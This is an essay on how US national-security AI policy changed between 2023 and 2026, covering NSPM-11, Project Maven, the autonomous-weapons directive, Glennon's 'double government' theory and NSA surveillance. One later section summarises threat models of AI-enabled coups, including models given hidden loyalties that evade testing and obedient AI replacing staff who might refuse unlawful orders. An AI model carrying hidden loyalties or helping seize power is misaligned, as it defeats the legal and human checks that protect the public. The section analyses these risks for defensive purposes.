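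How much regulation was removed depends on the new governance policy, which the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems (a body that sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers) had to write by 3 September. Trump told them to stay close to M-25-21, his budget office's 2025 guidance for civilian agencies, in which his officials had kept a category of high-impact AI that required testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight. If the policy for security agencies included the same requirements, much of Biden's framework would return. But they only had to follow the guidance "to the extent appropriate", which gives them plenty of room to depart from it. EPIC also has a point about timing, since the old bans ended on 5 June, before their replacements had been written.

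Trump's wording on surveillance is weaker than Biden's in one important way. It bans "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which adds little to existing law because unlawful surveillance was already banned and officials can authorise the rest. Biden's ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights was narrow, but a privacy officer could have checked a programme against it. Trump also wrote of privacy laws that protect "American citizens", while Biden's ban covered "individuals". The laws themselves still protect permanent residents and others, so this change may affect how staff understand their duties more than how courts rule.

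The rules on human control changed in a similar way. Biden's rule on casualty estimates put trained staff in charge before the strike. NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Someone who notices a bad strike afterwards and adjusts the software has arguably met that definition.

Trump's wording is broader than the framework's only on testing, where it covers all AI that the agencies adopt and not just high-impact systems. But the aims he listed are security, reliability and compatibility. He left out the framework's checks for discrimination and its instruction to guard against staff trusting AI too much.

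A few limits survived because they were also in acts of Congress, which Trump could not revoke. In the NDAA of December 2024, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. An earlier defence act also gives intelligence agencies' chief AI officers some duties.

### The Pentagon's strategy and the change of name

Hegseth signed his AI strategy for the Pentagon five months before NSPM-11, while NSM-25 was still formally in force. He wanted the department to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. He told staff to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI (AI that does not reliably do what its users intend).

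The strategy named seven priority projects. One would build AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another would give the whole workforce access to AI through GenAI.mil. The strategy applies across the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite imagery. It does not apply to the CIA or the FBI.

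Biden's framework and Hegseth's strategy therefore overlapped from January to June 2026. A presidential framework formally outranks a departmental board, but a programme manager who had to choose between Biden's risk assessment and Hegseth's 30-day target would have had reason to favour the target, because only Hegseth was still in office.

The "super intelligence" order of September 2026 changed much less. Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the former, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The vote decided the name, but the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already defines as AI, and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. NSPM-11 relies on the same legal definition, so the order did not change security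 agencies' duties. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. A narrower legal definition could exempt some systems from rules written for AI, but only Congress can enact one.

The order came with an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This praise expresses an attitude and does not bind any agency.

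### Project Maven under three presidencies

The largest military AI programme, Project Maven, kept growing while the rules changed. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, founded it in April 2017, three months into Trump's first term. Work was an Obama appointee who had stayed on, so it is hard to credit the project to either president's election. He wanted software to search the drone video from the war against Islamic State, because analysts had far more of it than they could watch.

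Google supplied some of the image recognition for Maven. When its part became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew its contract, and Palantir and other firms took over the work.

Biden's appointees expanded Maven. They moved much of the project to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, and in February 2024 American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That May, Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. A year later, under Trump, the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The order to make Maven a permanent programme and the war with Iran both came after that.

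Google also returned to military work. In February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and that December its Gemini model became the first on GenAI.mil.

Maven's history shows no break after Trump's defeat in 2020 or his return in 2024. Its user base seems to have grown fastest during a war rather than after an election. But Maven's survival does not prove that an election couldn't stop such a programme, because no major presidential candidate promised to end it and no president ordered it to end.

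### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has been even more stable, at least until 2026. The Defense Department issued it on 21 November 2012, two weeks after voters re-elected Obama. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on the wrong people or things. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

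The central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

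The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, according to the text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. A frontier model that suggests targets to an officer probably falls into that last group, since the officer still chooses the weapon and orders the strike. Biden's framework could have covered such a model as a high-impact use, although target selection was not among its listed examples. Software like Maven may come under neither document after June 2026 unless the new governance policy covers it.

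Trump's first administration left the directive almost unchanged. Biden's administration reissued it in January 2023 and, according to the Pentagon's announcement, kept the same standard of human judgment. An official told DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, that the update was "a clarification, not a major change". Any defence secretary could have rewritten the directive alone, yet it kept its core for more than 13 years under three presidents, including both of Trump's terms, while NSM-25, which the president issued, lasted 19 months.

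The directive may have lasted because it required little that commanders didn't already want. Officers have their own reasons to avoid weapons that fire at the wrong target. Unlike NSM-25, the directive also didn't have a political opponent's name on it.

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought this could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would offset the risk if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment by commanders.

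Others wanted only a modest change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a fairly obscure policy document had become the centre of an argument about whether the government has adequate limits on bombing with AI. A Senate committee voted to put the human-judgment standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

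The update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. Adoption has continued in the meantime. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Two months later, its planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

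### Did voters get what they chose?

Elections may change the written rules quickly, but agencies seem to adopt AI under every government. Biden and Trump both ordered faster adoption, wanted more suppliers and technical staff, and put part of their policy in a classified annex. Maven grew under both presidents. They disagreed mainly about how much checking should come before adoption.

Trump acted on inherited policies at very different speeds. He revoked Biden's general AI order within hours of returning to office, took 16 months to revoke NSM-25, and had left Directive 3000.09 in place throughout his first term. A new president has limited time, so an obscure security policy can wait unless something makes it urgent.

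A more optimistic reading is that NSPM-11 shows democracy working. Trump campaigned against Biden's AI policy, won, and then loosened it. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel Biden's AI order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise to repeal the order. NSPM-11 contains a ban on AI censorship, so at least one line in it goes back to a campaign promise.

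It is also hard to imagine Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, revoking the Biden administration's AI rules for national security. As vice president, she had presented the matching rules for civilian agencies. So the election very probably caused the change in the written rules.

It is less clear that voters chose it. The platform did not mention military or intelligence AI, and NSM-25 was issued only in October 2024, after millions of Americans had voted early. Parts of NSPM-11 were also responses to later events. Its terms for suppliers, for example, followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which broke out more than a year after the election. Voters picked a president who generally preferred fewer rules for AI, and he applied that preference to a subject that few of them had considered. Selection usually works this way in a representative democracy, and it is legitimate, but the election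 is weak evidence of what those voters wanted from the National Security Agency.

Even on the generous reading, the case shows that a president can tell agencies to do *more*. It doesn't show that a president can make them do less, which is what a constraint requires. If agencies already wanted the new models, NSPM-11 told them to do something they were already inclined to do. The White House evidently thought they needed pushing, since the order aimed, in the words of Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), to get them to "move faster". Some officials may have been reluctant, or just slow. But even a reluctant agency gives up less by adopting new software than by switching off a tool it relies on.

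### Is it easier to loosen than to tighten?

Legally, it is equally easy. Either takes one president's signature. The difference is in what has to happen afterwards.

Biden's October 2023 order gave officials 270 days to draft what became NSM-25, and they took almost a year. The agencies then needed time to appoint officers, set up boards, and list and test their systems, and Biden left office before the main safeguards took effect. Trump ended the obligation with one sentence, and an agency can stop writing risk assessments the same day.

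Adding a safeguard also takes more enforcement than removing one. A safeguard works only if somebody keeps checking that it is followed, which takes money and qualified staff that an administration can cut, as Hegseth did at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. When an agency is allowed to skip a step, nobody has to check that it does. Secrecy makes safeguards even harder to enforce, because few people are in a position to complain if an agency quietly ignores one.

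The 501 days are the best evidence that loosening the rules takes effort, since a president who disliked Biden's AI policy should otherwise have acted sooner. NSM-25 also had dozens of smaller tasks, such as agency guidance and procurement rules, and Trump had to tell every agency head to rewrite the relevant policies to match NSPM-11. Staff may keep using the old forms until those policies are rewritten. Faster adoption also requires things such as secure computers and trained users, which no president can create by signing an order.

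Republican presidents have not always loosened the rules. In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that people should be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. That December, Trump ordered civilian agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Biden's officials built on both. So the direction of change depends on the president's priorities at the time as well as on party, and perhaps on how threatening the competition looks.

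On balance, loosening the rules looks easier than tightening them, mainly because a restriction takes years of sustained work and a president has only four. A candidate who promises to restrain security agencies' use of AI would have to start on the first day in office and have the safeguards running well before the next election. Biden, by contrast, issued NSM-25 in the last three months of his term.

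### The missing evidence on practice

None of this shows that any agency used AI differently after 5 June 2026. The effect of revoking a safeguard depends on whether agencies were following it, and why. An agency that had ignored Biden's framework since the inauguration would not have changed its practices in June. An agency whose staff had come to see realistic testing as good engineering may have kept doing it. Only an agency that had applied the safeguards reluctantly would have behaved differently at once. Outsiders don't know how many agencies fit each description.

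The public figures measure adoption: the number of GenAI.mil users, the value of contracts, and the number of targets struck with Maven. They don't show whether an agency tested a model and then rejected it, how often an officer overruled a suggested target, or how many Americans appeared in a model's analysis of bought data. Researchers would learn more from studying the uses that Biden banned and Trump did not. If an intelligence agency began inferring people's religion from their faces in July 2026, the rule change would be the most likely explanation.

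Finding such a case would require records from before and after. If the agencies followed the framework in 2025, the national security adviser received an inventory of their high-impact systems that described each one's purpose and risks, and this would be the natural baseline. Trump's memorandum does not itself require another inventory, so unless the new governance policy does, there may be nothing to compare the first one with.

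## Why security programmes outlast governments

Trump told the agencies to do more with AI. Whether elections can constrain the agencies is tested harder when the winner has promised that they will do less, as Barack Obama did in 2008. He had attacked George W. Bush's policies on detention, surveillance and covert action, yet most of them continued after he took office. In *National Security and Double Government*, Glennon (2014) argues that this happened because presidents now have little control over the direction of security policy. If Glennon is right, voters can replace a president without changing how the agencies use AI.

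### What continued under Obama

Michael Glennon teaches law at Tufts University and was once legal counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He told Tufts Now, the university's news site, that he had expected some continuity in national policy, because changing it is like turning an aircraft carrier, but that he had not expected so much.

His list of continued policies fills several pages. Obama's lawyers claimed the power to hold terrorism suspects without trial and asked courts to dismiss lawsuits that might reveal state secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. By September 2012 Obama had authorised 283 drone strikes in Pakistan, six times as many as Bush had in eight years. John Rizzo, a former top lawyer at the CIA, said that apart from the interrogation programme, the new administration "changed virtually nothing"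 in the agency's existing work.

Some of Obama's defenders deny that he largely continued Bush's security policies. The civil liberties lawyer David Cole argued in The New Republic's *The War on Terror* that Obama's policy was not "Bush Lite". The clearest break was on interrogation, and Glennon concedes it. Two days after taking office, Obama ordered the CIA to close its secret prisons and follow the Army's rules for questioning prisoners. But Senate investigators later established that the CIA had last used its harsh methods in November 2007 and had held no prisoners since April 2008. Obama's order mattered because it stopped the agency from starting again, but he did not have to shut down an active programme.

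Guantánamo is also on Glennon's list, but it fits his theory badly. Obama ordered the prison closed in his first week in office. Congress stopped him by refusing to fund moving the prisoners, so elected politicians kept it open, and they did so openly.

### Double government

Glennon takes his theory from Walter Bagehot, a journalist who edited *The Economist*. Bagehot wrote in 1867 that Britain had two sets of institutions, an arrangement he called "double government". The monarchy and the House of Lords were the "dignified" institutions, whose ceremony won the public's obedience. The prime minister, the cabinet and the House of Commons were the "efficient" ones, which did the governing.

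In Glennon's American version, the president, Congress and the courts have become the dignified part. Several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the important security decisions. He calls them the "Trumanite network", after Harry Truman, the president who set up the CIA and the NSA. The network has no leader and no membership list, and Glennon insists that nobody conspired to create it. Its members are capable, hard-working people responding to the incentives of their jobs.

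Career employees also far outnumber the people a president brings in. In 2004, only 247 of the 668,000 civilian employees at the Defense Department and related agencies were political appointees, or about one in 2,700.

The most important incentive is that officials get blamed for too little security but don't bear the expense of too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitoring tool costs $100 million a year, and that switching it off would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one in a thousand. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the country would gain by switching it off. But the official who runs the tool keeps none of the savings, and if an attack follows, investigators will ask who made the decision. Keeping the tool is therefore safer for that official, almost regardless of what it costs. Glennon calls such programmes "sticky down", meaning they are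 easier to grow than to shrink.

A president who wants to shrink security programmes depends on the officials who run them for information and options. In 2009 military leaders gave Obama four options for sending troops to Afghanistan. He complained that two were unrealistic and the other two almost identical. An adviser warned him that four of the most senior defence leaders, including the defence secretary, might resign if he sent fewer troops than the military wanted. Frontier AI could deepen this dependence. Analysts already use language models to generate possible courses of action, so whoever instructs the model may narrow the options before a general sees them. But a president's own staff could also use a model to work out options that the generals left out.

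Members of Congress defer for similar reasons. They have to know something about everything from medical taxes to Syria, so they rely on the agencies' experts, who often draft the bills as well. Glennon argues that few voters know which of Bush's policies Obama kept, but that after an attack they would all learn who had voted to end one of them. Voters have little reason to study policies that stay the same whoever wins, and their ignorance makes it even safer for politicians to defer.

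### The explanations Glennon rejects

Glennon's 2015 book of the same name compares three explanations of why security policies continue, which Gene Healy of the libertarian Cato Institute sets out in Reason's *National Security State*. They may continue because the threats are real and the policies work, because presidents fear blame for an attack, or, as Glennon believes, because large organisations protect their budgets, staff and missions.

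He objects to the first explanation because presidents learn about threats from the people whose budgets depend on those threats. The phone records programme shows why this is a problem. NSA officials had presented it as the main tool in stopping dozens of plots, but one of those officials later conceded that it had stopped only one. An outsider could not have discovered this before the programme became public.

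He doesn't reject the second explanation outright, and Healy thinks it explains much of why programmes continue. Healy quotes the reporter Daniel Klaidman, who says Obama realised that a successful attack would devastate his presidency after a man tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his underwear on Christmas Day 2009. That fear was enough to make Obama cautious without any manipulation by officials.

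Glennon disagrees with writers who blame an "imperial presidency" that has taken too much power from Congress. He argues that a president *could* reverse security policy but almost never would, because the political damage would be too great. When Bill Clinton tried to end just one policy, the ban on gay people in the military, the uproar among officers and in Congress forced him into a compromise. Most presidential "orders" on security also start as drafts by the agencies that will carry them out.

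Experts also dominate trade, climate and banking policy, so security may be just another technical subject. Glennon partly agrees, but says security agencies are different because they can kill, jail and spy on people. Those powers are a good reason to worry more about security agencies, but they aren't evidence that a president has less control over the NSA than over the central bank.

Finally, he doubts that the press and public opinion can make up for weak institutions. Reporters need access to officials who have signed agreements not to talk, and few newspapers can pay someone to spend years looking for a source. This seems too pessimistic for 2013, when the press revealed the phone records programme, but that revelation depended on one contractor willing to break the law.

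### The case against Glennon

Jack Goldsmith, who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, agrees that the policies continued but thinks there were good reasons for it. In *The Cheney Fallacy*, he compared Bush and Obama on eleven subjects, from Guantánamo to targeted killing, four months into Obama's term. He found that Obama had copied most of Bush's programme, expanded some of it and narrowed a little. Opinio Juris' *Jack Goldsmith on Similarities and Differences in National Security* (2009) supports his choice of subjects. Goldsmith thinks the presidency gives anyone who holds it "a sober outlook on problems of national security".

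Goldsmith also argues that Bush's policies changed between 2002 and 2008, which is a stronger argument because outsiders can check it. In *Last Word (from Me) on Bush-Obama Continuity* (Goldsmith, 2012), he calls the early Bush approach to presidential power unprecedented and self-defeating. The Supreme Court struck down Bush's first military tribunals in 2006 and gave Guantánamo prisoners access to the courts in 2008, and Congress rewrote the laws on tribunals and surveillance. A contributor to the legal site Lawfare likewise notes that all three branches had pushed back by the end of Bush's presidency, and that many of the revised policies had much firmer support in legislation by then. Obama therefore had less reason to change the policies he inherited, because other institutions had already corrected them.

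Glennon replies that the corrections were mostly cosmetic, since fewer than 4% of releases from Guantánamo by 2010 followed a judge's order. But the government may have released other prisoners because it expected to lose in court, and his figure would not include them.

One vote from the 2008 campaign is hard for both men to explain. Senator Obama had promised to block any surveillance bill that gave phone companies immunity for helping the NSA. In July 2008, after winning the Democratic nomination, he voted for such a bill. He had not yet seen a president's intelligence briefings, and no general had limited his options. He may have wanted to avoid looking weak in the November election, in which case the election helped to produce the continuity.

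The University of Virginia's *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls the theory only partly correct, because the president has "ample power and control as well". It cites Obama's policies on Iran, Israel and Cuba, which the White House led in reality as well as in appearance. These are good examples of presidential control, but all three concern diplomacy, where a president can act through a few trusted people. To change how thousands of analysts use a database, a president needs their cooperation.

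Healy looked at four decisions about war under Obama. The security agencies got the troop increase in Afghanistan and the expansion of drone strikes that they wanted. They generally opposed the intervention in Libya, and some of their leaders seemed reluctant to fight Islamic State, but Obama went ahead with both. The agencies therefore got their way in two of the four cases, about what would be expected by chance, though four cases are very few.

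The theory is also hard to test. Glennon says that presidents and courts sometimes overrule the network, and that these exceptions help to keep up the illusion that elected officials are in charge. If both wins and losses for the network support the theory, no single case can refute it. Bob adds in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy* that it is often unclear who belongs to which side. Bush's own appointees, for example, pressed CIA analysts for evidence to justify invading Iraq. Bob points out that a stronger president would help if the network is the problem, but would make things worse if the problem is that the president is already too powerful.

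The law professor Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, explains much of the same continuity without assuming a ruling network. In *The Obama War Powers Legacy and the Internal Forces*, Ingber (2016) describes two kinds of pressure inside the executive branch. Some practices favour continuity, making it hard for a president to claim new powers or give up old ones. Others gradually expand existing claims. Together they make presidential power easier to expand than to reduce.

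When Obama took office, for example, Guantánamo prisoners were already suing for their release, and judges wanted to know whom the government claimed the power to hold. His lawyers had to answer by 13 March 2009, less than eight weeks after the inauguration and before any full review of the policy. They dropped Bush's term "enemy combatant" but claimed most of the same power. After that, giving up the power would have meant contradicting the government's own court filing.

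The same could happen with AI. Suppose lawyers under one president conclude that running a language model over messages an agency already holds is not a new search. Analysts then build their work around that opinion, and lawyers under the next president have to decide whether to call years of that work illegal. A new statute may not settle the matter, because executive branch lawyers will interpret it too. In *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, Ingber warns that changes in the law may be "necessary but insufficient".

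Ingber's account of how programmes persist is more persuasive than Glennon's because it needs no assumption about who secretly rules. It is also more hopeful, because a president who prepares early can change deadlines and review procedures more easily than the way several hundred officials think.

### What larger studies have found

Bush and Obama are only one pair of presidents. Three studies cover more cases, but none measures how elections affect secret programmes.

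In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), the political scientist Amy Zegart reviewed twelve major unclassified reports on intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001 and found 340 recommendations for improving US intelligence. Before the attacks of September 2001, the government had fully carried out only 35 of them (10%) and had done nothing about 268 (79%). Most of the recommendations were not carried out even though the presidency changed parties twice in that period and Congress changed hands in the 1994 elections.

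Her count shows that intelligence agencies are hard to reform, but not that the agencies were always to blame. Some recommendations needed action by Congress or the president, and some may have been bad ideas. Few had a president's full support, so the count reveals little about what happens when a new president makes one specific change a priority.

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used personnel records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to see who left after presidential elections. Senior career staff left at higher rates at the start of a presidential term, particularly in agencies whose political outlook differed from the new president's. So Truman's claim that permanent staff wait for a president to go is not always true. But the main federal personnel files leave out uniformed officers and the staff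 of the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. The study also tracks only departures, and a programme can continue after its manager leaves.

In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), Mattes, Leeds and Carroll measured changes in many countries' foreign policy by how much their votes in the UN General Assembly shifted from one year to the next. Votes shifted more when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the old one had, but this effect was smaller in democracies than elsewhere.

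UN votes are public and easy to change, since a leader only has to instruct an ambassador. If democracies are slow to change even these votes, it would be surprising if they quickly changed expensive secret programmes. But the comparison could mislead, because voters and interest groups help to keep a democracy's public positions steady, and they can't do that for a programme they have never heard of.

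### Trump's removals of security officials

Glennon wrote that no president could risk "a frontal assault on the Trumanite network". Trump and his appointees came close to trying one in his second term. The table lists some of the senior officials they removed.

| Date | Official | Post |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | General Charles Q. Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| February 2025 | Admiral Lisa Franchetti | Head of the Navy |
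| April 2025 | General Timothy Haugh | Director of the NSA and head of Cyber Command |
| May 2025 | Michael Collins | Acting chair of the council that writes joint intelligence assessments |
| August 2025 | Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse | Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| April 2026 | General Randy George | Army chief of staff |

They also forced out senior FBI officials and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force. Hegseth said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders. The mass resignations that Obama's adviser had feared in 2009 did not follow.

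Glennon thought that presidents defer to the network of security officials because the consequences of opposing it are too severe. Trump removed its most senior members and was willing to accept the consequences, which is strong evidence against this part of Glennon's theory. Obama probably had more power over his generals than he used.

The programmes changed much less than their leadership. The NSA had only an acting director for the rest of 2025, but there is no public evidence that it gave up a major form of collection. The Pentagon's AI office has had three leaders since the start of 2025, Radha Plumb, Doug Matty and Cameron Stanley, while the number of staff using generative AI grew about twentyfold. Maven also kept running when its director changed. Glennon had noticed that senior posts in earlier administrations stayed empty for months without any visible effect on policy.

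Some programmes did end. In February 2025 Trump's attorney general disbanded an FBI task force, set up in 2017, on foreign influence in American elections. A different election result would very probably have saved it, so in this case a vote changed what a security agency did. But the task force was small and new, many Republicans already distrusted it, and closing it took away nothing the president wanted to use.

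The removals leave two explanations for why the larger programmes survived. They may be too deeply rooted for any president to end, as Glennon would say, or Trump may have wanted to keep them. Telling these apart would require a case in which a president tried hard to end a large secret programme that the agencies value, and there has been no clear one since Glennon wrote. A determined president can, however, replace the people who run the programmes, as the events of 2025 and 2026 showed. If those people would have refused an unlawful order, replacing them removes a safeguard and leaves the programme in place.

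### Staff who obstruct and staff who refuse

Career staff can frustrate a president voters have just elected. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the White House giving orders and find that "nothing will happen". During the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, Richard Nixon wanted the Pentagon to send supply planes immediately, and he later described his exasperation at the delay. In 1975 a White House aide told investigators that the White House hadn't known about half of the legally doubtful things the intelligence agencies did. He asked why an agency that was happy with a programme would risk letting the president end it.

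But the same independence lets staff refuse an unlawful order. In March 2004, after new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that part of the NSA's warrantless surveillance was illegal, Attorney General John Ashcroft declined to approve it again. Bush then stopped the bulk collection of internet data.

The pause lasted four months. Justice Department and NSA lawyers found a different legal basis, and in July a judge on the secret surveillance court approved almost the same collection. The lawyers' earlier refusal had got a judge involved for the first time, but the collection resumed. Voters re-elected Bush that November without knowing any of this, because the *New York Times* had held back its story on the wider programme at his administration's request. The newspaper published it in December 2005.

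Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led US forces in Latin America, announced in October 2025 that he would retire early. Six weeks earlier, the military had begun killing people on boats that it said were smuggling drugs, and Holsey had reportedly raised concerns. The strikes continued after he left. One person's refusal seldom stops a programme unless others also refuse or the public finds out.

### When AI does the work instead

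Staff can refuse or report an order only if somebody needs them to carry it out. Suppose each person in a secret programme has a 1% chance of reporting serious abuse to someone outside it. If 200 people work on the programme and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people remain, the chance falls to 5%.

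The real figures are surely lower, because agencies select and train people to keep secrets, and colleagues influence one another. Many programmes with hundreds of staff have stayed secret for years. But with fewer staff, misuse is clearly less likely to come out before the next election, so officials have less reason to fear voters.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take this argument much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. Seizing power illegally has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

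The report describes three routes to such a coup. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a small group could keep the most powerful models to itself and use them to plan, persuade or hack better than anyone who might stop it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments and companies build systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups, test those systems for hidden loyalties, and share control among several bodies.

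The first route applies to ordinary abuse as well as to extreme cases such as a coup. An official who wants profiles of political opponents currently needs analysts to compile them, but with access to a sufficiently capable and obedient model, the official might be able to get them without analysts.

One objection is that people are a weaker safeguard than the argument assumes. Thousands of NSA employees and contractors worked on or near the phone records programme, yet it took Edward Snowden to expose it. The objection is fair for programmes that staff believe are legal, as many did in that case, but less convincing for plainly criminal orders. Leaders may avoid giving such orders because they expect staff to refuse, so the safeguard could be working even when nobody has to refuse.

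AI systems could also refuse, perhaps more reliably than people, because they have no income or career to protect. If developers trained a model never to compile files on political opponents, every copy might decline. But someone could change every copy by retraining the model, which would be much faster than retraining 200 analysts. A model that refused on a secret network would also be unable to alert an inspector or a member of Congress unless someone had built a channel for it.

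It is also unclear what "following the law" would mean for a model inside a secret programme. In 2004 one set of government lawyers thought the NSA's collection was legal and the next set did not. A model that accepted the official legal opinion would have helped until March of that year, stopped, and started again in July. A model that relied on its own reading of the law might have refused throughout, but unelected software would then be overruling the president's lawyers. Trump chose the first approach in NSPM-11, which requires AI to be controllable and holds commanders responsible for its use. This approach is easier to defend democratically, but it depends heavily on the judgment of the lawyers, some of whom Trump had already replaced.

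Some people will object that obedient AI is what voters need. If Glennon is right that staff quietly frustrate elected leaders, replacing some of those staff with software would strengthen voters' control over the agency. A president who banned the profiling of citizens could have the ban written into every copy of a model, without persuading thousands of analysts. An AI tool also has no career to protect. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers within months, although it did not use AI any less.

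Whether obedient AI makes elections more powerful therefore depends mostly on what the president wants and who can check the president's actions. Obedient AI would help a president who wants to impose a lawful limit, but it would be even more useful to one who wants to break the law, because that president has more to fear from human staff. Better records could reduce this danger, since a model can log every request it receives, which few human analysts do. But the log protects the public only if someone outside the president's control can read it.

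Most of the staff are still in their jobs. People still order the strikes that Maven proposes, and much of the Pentagon's use of language models is office work. No agency has published how many analysts AI has replaced, or whether it has taken away anyone's chance to refuse an order. The danger Davidson and colleagues describe is therefore mainly a forecast, but agencies are deciding now which jobs to automate, and a later president might find it slow and expensive to hire people back.

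## What changed in surveillance after 2013, and why

In June 2013 journalists began publishing secret documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had copied. Congress, three presidents, American judges and a European court have since placed limits on the programmes he exposed. Their efforts make up the longest public record of attempts to restrain a secret technical programme. The programmes predate frontier AI, but agencies could now have a model read the data the programmes collect. Anyone who wanted to restrain the model would have to go through the same institutions.

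The NSA stopped collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2015. But its other main programme, under Section 702, had almost four times as many foreign targets in 2025 as in 2013.

### How the two programmes worked

The government based the phone records programme on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 2006 its judges ordered large phone companies to send the NSA daily records of their customers' calls. The records included the two numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not what anyone said. Government lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because nobody could know in advance which ones would matter.

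To search the records, an analyst started with a phone number that the NSA reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts. If each phone had 75 contacts, the third round alone would reach 421,875 numbers (75³). The NSA started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but those could lead to the records of millions of people.

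Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, so that agencies could collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each person. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains how Section 702 works, as does the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies.

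1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write certifications. Each covers a broad subject, such as international terrorism, and comes with rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results.
2. The surveillance court checks the rules against the statute and the Constitution, and can approve them for up to a year. The judges do not approve individual targets.
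3. Analysts choose the targets, who must be foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have useful intelligence.
4. The government sends orders, called directives, to American communications companies, which must hand over the targets' messages.
5. The agencies store the messages and search them later, sometimes by typing in an American's name, phone number or email address.

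The fifth step causes most of the controversy. Suppose a man in Ohio emails a business partner in Istanbul whom the NSA has targeted. The agency may collect both sides of the correspondence, because it is targeting only the partner. If the partner matters to an open FBI investigation, an FBI agent interested in the man in Ohio can search for his email address and read his messages, though the agent would need a court order to get them from his email provider. Critics call this a backdoor search. ODNI replies that a search gathers no new data, because the agency already holds the messages.

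Section 702 is the largest programme under FISA. It had 89,138 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025. In 2025, only 606 people were targets of FISA surveillance that required an individual court order.

### From the leak to a new law

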